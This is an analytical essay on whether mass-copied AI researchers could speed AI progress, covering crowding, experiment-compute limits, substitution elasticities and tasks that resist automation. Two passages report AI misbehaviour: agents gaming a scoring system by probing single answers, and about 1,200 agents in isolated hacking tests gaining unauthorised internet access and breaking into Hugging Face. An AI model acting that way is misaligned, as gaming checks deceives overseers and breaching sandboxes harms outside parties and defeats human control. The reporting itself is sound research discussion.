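Nobody has measured p, and Trammell's case rests on reasoning about how AI research works. A training run is partly a chain of computations, each of which needs the result of the one before. More chips let a company do more runs side by side, but shortening a single run takes better technology, such as faster chips. The copies also have to choose different plans, learn from one another's results and combine what they find.

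A company also can't avoid these steps by trying every possible setting of a model's weights at once. A model with 10 trillion weights of one bit each has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Storing them all with today's technology would require a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

Trammell thinks that in the past, a lack of researchers usually limited progress more than a lack of ways to combine their work. If so, history provides little evidence of where the ceiling is. He concludes only that the ceiling might delay or prevent an explosion, and he accepts several obvious objections. Copies can start with identical weights and the same background information, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Switching from people to copies could therefore raise the ceiling a great deal at once. It would rise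 further if copies could exchange their internal states directly, although this wouldn't shorten training runs.

Another reply is that a company with more copies than it can use could have the spare ones work on better coordination tools. Trammell answers that this work is also research, with the same limits. The company could also use its chips to run fewer, faster copies, or to give each copy more time to think. That would speed up chains of reasoning, but the copies would still have to wait for experiments.

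Chan and colleagues accept that the standard equation may fail for extremely large workforces, because economists have tested it only against growth of a few per cent a year. Trammell's argument is convincing against forecasts of unlimited speed but much weaker against a tenfold speed-up, because it gives no reason to think the ceiling is below ten times the current pace.

To find out, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The history of such a problem could also help, by showing whether past improvements work independently of one another or only in combination. Researchers could have found the independent ones all at the same time, but they probably had to find the others one after another.

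### Nine agents on one problem

In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported an experiment with a team of nine agents, each running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This task stands in for the AI safety problem of how people could supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

In the main version, a small model judged which of two chat replies was better. Its judgements were often wrong, and the agents had to use them to train a model eight times as large. A score of 0 meant the larger model was no better than the small one, and a score of 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost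 about $18,000.

This comparison favors the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They also tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they sometimes abused this, for example by changing a single answer to see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer.

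Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on other kinds of data. Both worked on mathematics, but only the best one worked on programming. They then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved performance by half a point, which could have been chance, though they suspect they had not set it up well.

Automated researchers have since had more success with larger models. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). The best methods reduced them significantly with little loss of general ability, and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

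The April experiment also gives direct evidence of crowding. Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents, giving each agent in one team a different, loosely worded research direction and the other team none. The agents without directions soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The team with directions improved faster and finished with a higher score.

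Even nine copies pursued similar ideas until people gave them different starting points, and the copies were not good at choosing different ones themselves. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance, the list also leaned heavily towards self-training. Generating more ideas and having the model debate them helped, but did not solve the problem.

How the agents shared results also mattered. In early trials, they did best when each had a copy of all the team's findings in its own workspace. They did worse when they had to search a database, because they found only what they already knew to look for. Nine agents can each browse everything, but in a team of a million, no copy could read more than a tiny fraction of the others' findings. The company would need some way to choose what each one sees.

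Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle do months of human research in hours. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they didn't compare teams of different sizes. Each training run also took up to two hours, so a discovery that needed ten runs in sequence could take 20 hours, however many agents were available.

### Tasks that help or hurt a team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared teams of agents with single agents. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task and type of team. In some teams, the agents worked independently, and a program simply joined their answers together. In others, they reported to a lead agent, debated as equals, or did some of both. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent.

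| Tasks | Best type of team, compared with one agent | Worst type of team, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | +6% | −11% |
| Work in a computer's command line | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, several agents could look into different sources at once, which a single agent had to go through one by one. Every type of team did worse than a single agent at the Minecraft tasks, where each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, laid out the materials and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the materials and a third to do the crafting. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and messages between the agents used up much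 of the budget.

By Kim and colleagues' measure, coordination added 58% to a single agent's work when the agents worked independently and 515% when they had a lead agent and also talked to one another. But checking helped contain mistakes. In the agents' logs, coordination failures multiplied errors an estimated 17-fold in teams of independent agents and about fourfold in teams where a lead agent checked the work. The effect on final results was much smaller, with teams failing roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

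Teams also tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. As models improve, single agents will exceed 45% on more tasks, so the work that benefits from a team should shift towards harder problems.

These results probably understate what mass copying could achieve. Because the total budget was fixed, each member of a team could take fewer steps than an agent working alone. A company with enough chips for millions of copies could give each one a full budget. On tasks whose steps must be done in order, extra copies might then add nothing, but they needn't make the results worse. The experiment also used models no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were well behind the best by December 2026. Kim and colleagues' formula for predicting performance accounts for only 37% of the variation, so it is a poor guide to how teams of a thousand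 or a million would perform.

Chan and colleagues describe one case of copies coordinating on a larger scale. OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So more than a thousand copies can organise themselves without anyone designing a system for them, at least for an attack. The incident doesn't show whether they achieved much more than a few dozen would have.

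### More copies or better copies

Adding copies of a model doesn't help with work the model can't do. Ho and Whitfill write that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. When all the researchers can do the job, the question is how many ordinary ones it takes to replace an outstanding one.

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's informal survey, the median answer was that a company whose researchers were all as good as its best one would progress 6.25 times as fast. To get the same gain from ordinary researchers, it would need 39 times as many if λ is 0.5, and about 450 times as many if λ is 0.3. The stronger the crowding, the more a company gains from better copies compared with more copies. But the 6.25 figure comes from eight people's guesses about human researchers. In a METR research note (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill say that the most uncertain link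 in the feedback loop is the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress.

The standard growth equation does not distinguish between the number of researchers and their ability. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), an economist at the research organisation GovAI, points out that the equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford. He finds this implausible and replaces the single measure of software quality with two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it can do with a given amount of computing power.

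In his model, neither can replace the other. If AI could do half of all research tasks, even unlimited copies would make research only about six times as productive, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI learned to do more tasks but became no more efficient, the company would have to spread the same AI workforce across all of them, and progress would slow as ideas got harder to find.

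Each therefore has its own version of r, and progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's estimates of how long a task models can complete half the time. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of this growth to software and estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives an r of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

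For efficiency, he estimates that the work done per unit of computing power has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold. The return is therefore only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In 49% of his simulations, both returns were above 1. The return for efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of simulations, which suggests that the supply of AI labour is more likely to hold back progress than the range of tasks AI can do.

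This result doesn't mean that the number of copies matters more than their quality. Tadepalli counts better work on the same task as a gain in efficiency, so he assumes that many mediocre attempts can replace one excellent one within each task. He considers this more plausible for a single task than for research as a whole. He also measures research effort by staff alone. If we use Ho and Whitfill's estimate that OpenAI's staff and computing power together grew about 3.2-fold a year, the return to efficiency falls to about 0.8.

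Many attempts can replace one excellent one mainly when each takes little time and computing power to check. Wen and colleagues could score every method automatically, and they question whether such problems need good research judgement or just a wide enough variety of ideas. A million mediocre copies might do very well on these problems if they didn't all try the same thing. But if a single test occupies thousands of chips for weeks, a company can run only a few, and it would gain far more from copies that are better at choosing which tests to run.

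## Would limited computing power for experiments slow the copies down?

AI researchers can rarely work out on paper whether a new method will improve a model. They usually have to train models with and without it and compare the results, which takes chips. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips for 1,000 experiments a week, or one per researcher. If it replaced the researchers with a million equally able copies but added no chips for experiments, each copy could run one experiment about every 19 years.

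The company as a whole still runs 1,000 experiments a week, but a thousand times as much thought goes into each one. If careful thought can largely make up for missing experiments, research might go hundreds of times faster. But if each discovery takes a fixed number of experiments, however well the copies choose them, research hardly speeds up.

Moving chips from other uses to experiments wouldn't help much. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and the final training of released models only 10%. Cancelling the final training runs would have allowed 11% more experiments. Also taking the chips that run OpenAI's models would roughly double the number of experiments, but would leave no chips to run the copies.

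### How easily thought can replace experiments

The growth equation treats research effort, E, as a single number. To include experiments, economists build E from two inputs, experiment compute (K) and research labour (L):

E = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of computing power, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Economists call this a production function with constant elasticity of substitution because σ stays the same however much of each input the company uses.

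- **If σ is above 1**, labour and computing power are substitutes. With enough labour, research effort can grow without limit even if experiment compute stays fixed.
- **If σ is exactly 1**, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). There is still no limit, but extra labour adds much less.
- **If σ is below 1**, the two inputs are complements. Research effort then has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise.

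The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows and experiment compute doesn't, if both have equal weight.

| σ | Effort with twice the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 times | 330 times | None |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 32 times | None |
| 0.89 | 1.40 times | 15 times | 270 times |
| 0.83 | 1.40 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.7 | 1.38 times | 4.5 times | 5 times |
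| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change | No change |

Doubling a company's staff would give much the same result in every row but the last. With a thousand times the labour, effort would range from unchanged to 330 times as high. Progress speeds up less than effort rises, because of crowding. If λ is 0.5, a 32-fold increase in effort makes progress less than six times as fast.

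In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out when progress would keep accelerating if AI could do all the research and the stock of chips stayed fixed. If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1, which is the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1, r × (1 − γ) has to be above 1, which is harder to meet. If σ is below 1, improvements would have to get easier to find as software gets better. In that case, human researchers could have set off an explosion without any help from AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

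These conditions describe the long run. With σ slightly below 1, progress could still become many times faster before it approached the ceiling.

### Two opposite estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, which gives fewer than 30 observations. They infer σ from how companies respond to prices. When chips become cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily replace one with the other should buy many more chips per researcher, while a company that can't should change the ratio only a little.

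The baseline version measures the computing input as the amount of computing power available for research. It estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor, at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When wages rose by 1% relative to the price of computing power, companies used about 2.6% more computing power per employee. On this estimate, labor and computing power are strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips for experiments wouldn't stop an explosion.

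The other version counts experiments. It assumes that researchers have to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, so each test takes more computing power as those models grow. The number of experiments is research compute divided by the computing power used to train the company's leading models. If researchers can learn the same from experiments a thousandth of that size, the number is a thousand times higher, but this doesn't affect σ as long as the factor stays constant. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

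The two versions disagree because computation became much cheaper relative to wages while large experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computation as its price fell, as they would if it could replace staff. But the largest training runs grew faster than computation got cheaper, so the price of an experiment near that size rose relative to wages. Measured by that price, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on something that was getting more expensive, so they probably can't do without it.

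Whitfill and Wu don't know which version is right. The baseline has better data, but accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have changed if the baseline were correct.

The data are poor for both versions. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that implies nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs. Getting the ratio wrong would matter only if the true ratio changed over the years. The problem is worse for the version that counts experiments, because a fixed ratio means that each company could run the same number of large experiments every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate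 badly wrong. The baseline estimate also falls to 1.49 when only data from 2020 onwards are used, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1.

A third estimate came out of a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Whitfill and Wu had posted an early version of their work. Better algorithms let researchers run the same experiment with less computation, so the price of a useful experiment fell even faster than the price of computation. When Whitfill and Wu recalculated the baseline assuming that algorithms become twice as efficient every eight months, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in all these checks, but this one moves the estimate from above the threshold of 1 to slightly below it, close enough that the true value could be on either side.

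In a later post on the forum, Ho and Whitfill instead assumed that σ is 1 and estimated γ, the weight of computing power. In a competitive market, γ should equal the share of research spending that goes to computing power, which they guessed was between 0.59 and 0.75. Their central value of about two thirds cuts their estimates of r to a third of what they would otherwise be. Even at 0.59, the central estimates of r would fall to between 0.5 and 0.8, too low for progress to accelerate.

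Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) go further in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treating experiment compute as the only input to better algorithms. They do this partly for simplicity and partly because they find it plausible that computing power is the main constraint. In their model, a million copies with no extra chips for experiments would add nothing to algorithmic progress.

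### Getting more from each experiment

Sceptics have also borrowed values of σ from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which would limit AI progress to five or six times today's pace. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson reports that economists' estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap progress at between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

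He doubts that these numbers apply to AI research. Economists typically estimated them from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and as the table shows, results from a doubling are weak evidence about a thousandfold increase. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Estimates tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise production around the input they have most of. Fast copies might reorganise AI research within days or weeks.

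Davidson lists several ways in which copies could get more from a fixed stock of chips:

- They could test ideas on smaller models and predict the results for large ones.
- They could design better experiments, choose more promising ideas to test and stop failing experiments early.
- They could make the code for each experiment run more efficiently.
- They could improve models in ways that need few large experiments, such as giving an existing model better tools.

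Only one of these routes has to work. Based on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, Davidson thinks a ceiling below 10 times today's pace is implausible and one below 30 times is somewhat implausible. That puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. At those values, a shortage of experiment compute matters little until the labour supply has grown about 100,000-fold. These are judgements about work that nobody has done yet, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could simply insist on a lower ceiling.

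He has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on σ. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs double, so research effort in the formula also doubles, whatever σ is. The condition for acceleration is then r above 1, the same as it would be without a shortage of chips.

This only works if experiments on models of a given ability remain useful. If copies have to test their ideas near the size of the largest training runs, better algorithms don't let them run more experiments, because the experimental models and the largest models become more capable at the same rate. A company could avoid this for a while by making its existing models need less computing power instead of building more capable ones, but it would then get more copies without making them smarter.

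Davidson replies that the past decade is evidence against the need for near-frontier experiments. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size. If such experiments had been essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

### Improvements that need large models

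A key question, according to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, is whether important algorithmic improvements carry over from small models to larger ones. If they do, copies can make most of their discoveries using little computing power. The best evidence that many don't comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025).

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made the main stage of language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Together, the innovations they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Even with generous allowances for untested innovations, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

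They then trained models of different sizes and found much of the missing gain. The LSTM, an older design for processing text, needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They extended this trend to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023, which is less than the largest models used, and estimated that switching from the LSTM to an early transformer reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about 350.

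By contrast, researchers' refinements to the transformer since 2017 helped by about the same factor at every size tested. Copies could have found these with small experiments, but most reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two each. In this reconstruction, 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from two changes that help more at larger sizes.

One was the transformer, and the other was a correction to the scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, its training data and the computing power used. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra computing power into larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers should increase model size and data equally. The two approaches are about equally efficient for small models, but at the same 2023 level of computing power,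 the corrected one was 3.7 times as efficient.

Chan and colleagues cite both sets of scaling laws as evidence that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments. But according to Gundlach and colleagues, Kaplan's group got its formula wrong partly because its models were too small. Extrapolation is clearly possible, but an error that hardly matters in the experiments can have large effects on the final model.

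Small experiments can mislead researchers. Some methods look unimpressive or even harmful in a small model but prove valuable in a large one, and others look good in a small model but fail in a large one. In a February 2026 review of software progress, Epoch AI quotes a researcher who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as saying that this happens to many innovations. Epoch AI adds that training GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time, though such training became very important for later models.

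These findings weaken Davidson's argument from history. If much of the measured progress came from using a few innovations in ever larger training runs, progress could have continued even while researchers were finding fewer important innovations. Steady progress would then be weak evidence that researchers could manage without large experiments.

With a fixed stock of chips, the copies might also find excellent algorithms that they can't use until they get more hardware.

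However, the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues comes from tiny models, with at most 29 million weights. They extrapolated from these to training runs that use about 100,000 times as much computing power, and the trends may not hold over so large a range. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when they varied the measured difference in trend between the two designs by up to 25% in either direction. But they couldn't rule out that better settings would have made the LSTM more competitive at larger sizes. They also didn't test better training data themselves, which Epoch AI considers another major source of progress and a better explanation for recent gains made without much growth in training compute.

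Past research may also be a poor guide to the methods copies would look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found methods suited to large training runs because they expected more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, companies would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university researchers already do. A large AI workforce could put far more effort into that search than anyone has so far.

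Davidson gave a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements alone would raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold within a year. In its review, Epoch AI expects strong bottlenecks and puts the chance of a similar gain at about 15%, which is within Davidson's range. A smaller acceleration is still possible under either estimate.

### What companies could measure

To choose between the two versions, researchers need to know whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues regard this as unsettled. They conclude from Whitfill and Wu's results that a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible if the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to that of the largest training runs.

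AI companies probably have much of the necessary data. For each improvement in their recent models, they could report the smallest experiment that clearly showed the benefit and the size of the training run that eventually used it. If the ratio has stayed constant for years, the version that counts near-frontier experiments gains support. If the experiments have steadily shrunk relative to the final run, researchers are getting better at extrapolating, and the baseline is closer to the truth. Yearly records of spending on experiments would also replace Whitfill and Wu's assumption of a constant one third.

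Records like these show what companies chose to do, but not what they could have done with a different mix of staff and chips. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much progress they make. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying both labour and computing power, and note that this would be cheaper with AI labour than with human staff.

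Using AI labour would also make it easier to tell which value of σ is right. A company can double a human team at most a few times, and at that scale nearly all the values of σ in the table predict similar results. But one group of AI copies could supply a hundred or a thousand times as much labour as another, with the same chips for experiments, and the predictions would then differ widely. The company would still have to check whether the winning methods work in its largest models. Ho and Whitfill point out that this can take as much computing power as a frontier training run, which very few organisations can afford.

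## Would data and tasks that resist automation slow them down?

Even with enough chips for every experiment, the copies would need data to train the next model. Past models learned mostly from internet text and examples of good work by experts. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Experts may also struggle to write useful examples for a model that already does the work better than they do.

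A fast take-off would use up the supply of human-written text sooner, since people don't write more when AI research speeds up. If progress became ten times as fast and each step still needed as much new text as before, a two-year supply would last about ten weeks.

The copies might find ways to learn more from the text that already exists. Cunningham and colleagues mention an argument that most algorithmic progress has worked this way, which would mean that data won't become a bottleneck. Epoch AI reports a similar finding in its review of software progress, but calls it weak evidence because small changes to the calculation sometimes reversed the result.

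The copies could also produce better data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most recent software progress. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and synthetic data, meaning text written by models. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments in which models practise tasks. Copies could do much of this filtering, writing and building.

But a model can learn only so much from another model's writing. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its larger teacher's ability and took about 3% of the computing power to train. A company could use this method to make its copies cheaper to run, but it needs feedback from another source to get a model that is better than its teacher.

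### Practice that a computer can mark

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often provide that feedback. A program checks the model's attempts against a known result or a set of software tests, and training reinforces the approaches that worked. DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way. Nobody has to demonstrate a solution, so the model can find methods that no expert would have shown it.

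This works best when checks are quick, cheap and accurate. If a software test takes one second, one computer can check more than 80,000 attempts a day. If a biologist has to grow cells for a week to test a prediction, a thousand more copies can suggest more experiments but can't make the cells grow faster. Chan and colleagues therefore expect advances in fields like biology to depend more on slow, noisy or expensive results from the physical world.

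AI research is closer to programming. Agents can change a training method, run it and see whether the model improves, as Karpathy's agent did, although large tests need scarce chips. So the software loop could speed up even if AI improved slowly at biology. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that help find better algorithms "narrow" and those that matter to the wider economy "broad". They also consider a case less favourable to a take-off, in which models become excellent at optimising a measurable target but not at the other work that better algorithms require.

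### How far these skills carry over

That case is more likely if skills learned on checkable tasks carry over poorly to work that is hard to grade. The evidence on this from 2025 and 2026 is thin and mixed. One reason, according to Situational Intelligence's *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), is that many tests of agents use narrow tasks with checkable answers and so leave out open-ended research.

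Work that passes an automatic check may still not be good enough to use. Chan and colleagues cite a March 2026 study of SWE-bench, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to grade models' fixes to real software. Many of the fixes that passed were not good enough to go into the main version of the software. GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment managed the engineering but not the research.

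Models also seem to be getting better at judging research. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems sometimes predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. One automated system came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. But choosing between ideas that someone has already written down is easier than deciding what to study.

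Epoch AI discounts benchmark gains only slightly because it sees models generalising "to some extent" beyond the tests, though it can't say how far. If models generalise only partly, people will have to keep doing some research tasks for a while after AI has taken over the rest.

### The limit set by the last 10%

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 days of work that AI can speed up and 10 days that it can't. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, so it goes just over five times as fast. Even if AI does its part instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so it can never go more than ten times as fast, however many copies the company runs.

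In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) calls such tasks weak links. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He argues that growth will accelerate only once AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) finds that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

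The tenfold limit holds only while people still have to do 10 days of the work. If the next model can do half of that work, the limit rises to 20 times, and if the model after that halves the remainder, it rises to 40 times. Hindustan Times quotes a scenario from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in which the gain over human-only research goes from tenfold to a hundredfold and then a thousandfold, and remaining bottlenecks "are soon overcome". This could happen if faster research quickly produces models that can do the remaining tasks. But the limit could last a long time if each of those tasks is much harder to automate than the last.

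### Cheaper copies and more capable copies

Tadepalli's October 2026 model describes this race. AI can do a share α (alpha) of all research tasks, and only people can do the rest. L is the number of human researchers, and X is the amount of AI labour, measured as an equivalent number of researchers. As long as people do only the tasks that AI can't, the company's research capacity is:

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

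Here σ is again an elasticity of substitution, but between different research tasks instead of between labour and experiment compute. Tadepalli assumes that it is below 1, so the tasks are complements and research capacity has a ceiling:

ceiling = L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

The table shows this ceiling as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone.

| σ | People must do 50% of tasks | 10% | 4% | 1.6% |
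|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 10 times | 25 times | 63 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times | 625 times | 3,900 times |
| 0.61 | 6 times | 370 times | 3,800 times | 40,000 times |

If people still do 10% of the work and σ is 0, research can reach at most ten times its old level, as in the 100-day project. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the ceiling is much higher, because plentiful AI work partly makes up for scarce human work. For instance, a company might test twenty ideas instead of waiting for a senior researcher to pick the best one.

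By Tadepalli's figures, the last two steps in the table, from 10% to 4% and from 4% to 1.6%, each require one doubling of METR's time horizon (the length of task that models can complete half the time). Without more computing power for training, a doubling would take about 285 days at the recent pace of software progress, or about a month if that progress became ten times as fast.

Whether a company should make its copies cheaper or more capable depends on how close it is to the ceiling. The next table applies Tadepalli's formula to two companies where people must do 10% of the tasks and σ is 0.61. It again gives research capacity as a multiple of what the staff could do alone.

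| AI labour compared with human staff | Research capacity | If AI labour doubles | If people must do only 5% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 11 times | 20 times | 11 times |
| 10,000 times | 315 times | 332 times | 1,360 times |

The first company has too few copies, so cheaper copies would nearly double its research capacity. More capable copies would add almost nothing, because the company would have to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. The second company is like one with 2,000 human researchers and 20 million copies. Doubling its AI labour would add only about 5% to its research capacity, but halving the share of tasks that people must do would more than quadruple that capacity.

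A company that runs millions of copies would therefore gain more from better copies than from more copies at first, but this would probably reverse over time. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of total research effort raises the ceiling about 11-fold but makes AI only about 2.1 times as efficient. After three doublings, the second company's ceiling would be about five times as high as its supply of AI labour, so the number of copies would limit its progress.

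Tadepalli's conditions for lasting acceleration use two elasticities. A 1% improvement in AI technology raises the AI labour from each unit of computing power by η% (eta) and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ% (mu). With λ for crowding and β for how quickly improvements get harder to find, both of these must hold:

- **Cheaper copies:** λ × η > β
- **More capable copies:** λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

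This is the same as requiring both of his versions of r to be above 1. Cheaper copies can therefore be enough while the ceiling is far away, but they can't sustain the acceleration alone.

On Tadepalli's central figures, the second condition holds easily. Software progress shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by about 69% a year, and the condition requires just under 30%, or about 58% if σ is 0. But he uses the lengths of only 96 tasks to infer how much work each doubling of the horizon automates. At the low end of his range, the share shrinks by just 37% a year, which is too slow to meet the condition if σ is 0.

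The model also measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It assumes an AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, so a short task that depends on trust or unusual judgement counts as easy. If AI could never do 1% of the work, the ceiling would be 100 times when σ is 0, but more than 100,000 times when σ is 0.61. Tadepalli took the 0.61 from a model of the whole economy, so it may be wrong for research tasks. His model also leaves out experiment compute, and counts superhuman judgement about what to study only as a gain in efficiency.

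### How fast automation has to be

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ask a similar question about the whole economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Their model includes a technological feedback loop, in which advances in one field make research in others more productive, and an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if together the loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

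In the simplest version of the model in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, the threshold for explosive growth is only 13% of tasks if AI automates every sector equally. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much as automating one in ordinary goods production. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years.

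These results assume that extra AI work can always make up for a shortage of human work (σ = 1). With stronger bottlenecks, each addition to the AI workforce raises output by a smaller percentage than the last, as when doubling the copies in the second company added only 5%. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening". They show that explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset it. Whether growth becomes explosive therefore depends on how quickly the share of tasks done by humans shrinks, as well as how large it is at any one time.

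This result shows what is possible, but doesn't imply a take-off within weeks or months. The six-year simulation leaves out the stronger bottlenecks, and if the feedback is only just strong enough, explosive growth could take many decades to develop. The model also assumes the economy can add chips, which a software-driven intelligence explosion can't rely on. Chan and colleagues conclude that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion, but that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

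### Tasks that might stay with people

Predictions about which tasks will stay hard to automate have often been wrong. Designing new algorithms seemed fairly safe from automation until May 2025, when Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began designing them. According to Hindustan Times, it saved 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power and sped up the training of the company's Gemini model by 1%.

Judging which research is worthwhile is more likely to resist automation. Cunningham and colleagues cite a "lack of taste" as a reason human labour could become a bottleneck. Feedback on such choices can take months, so a model has few examples to learn from. Companies could create more by hiding the results of old experiments and training models to predict them. That would teach a model to choose among the kinds of ideas people have already tried, but perhaps not to recognise a valuable new one.

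Getting data from outside parties may also resist automation. Hindustan Times gives the example of negotiating for a collection of undigitised scientific papers. Copies could find the collection and draft an offer, but its owner might take weeks to reply, insist on dealing with a person or refuse to sell. More copies wouldn't speed up the owner's decision. Still, the delay would hold back the whole project only if the company needed those papers.

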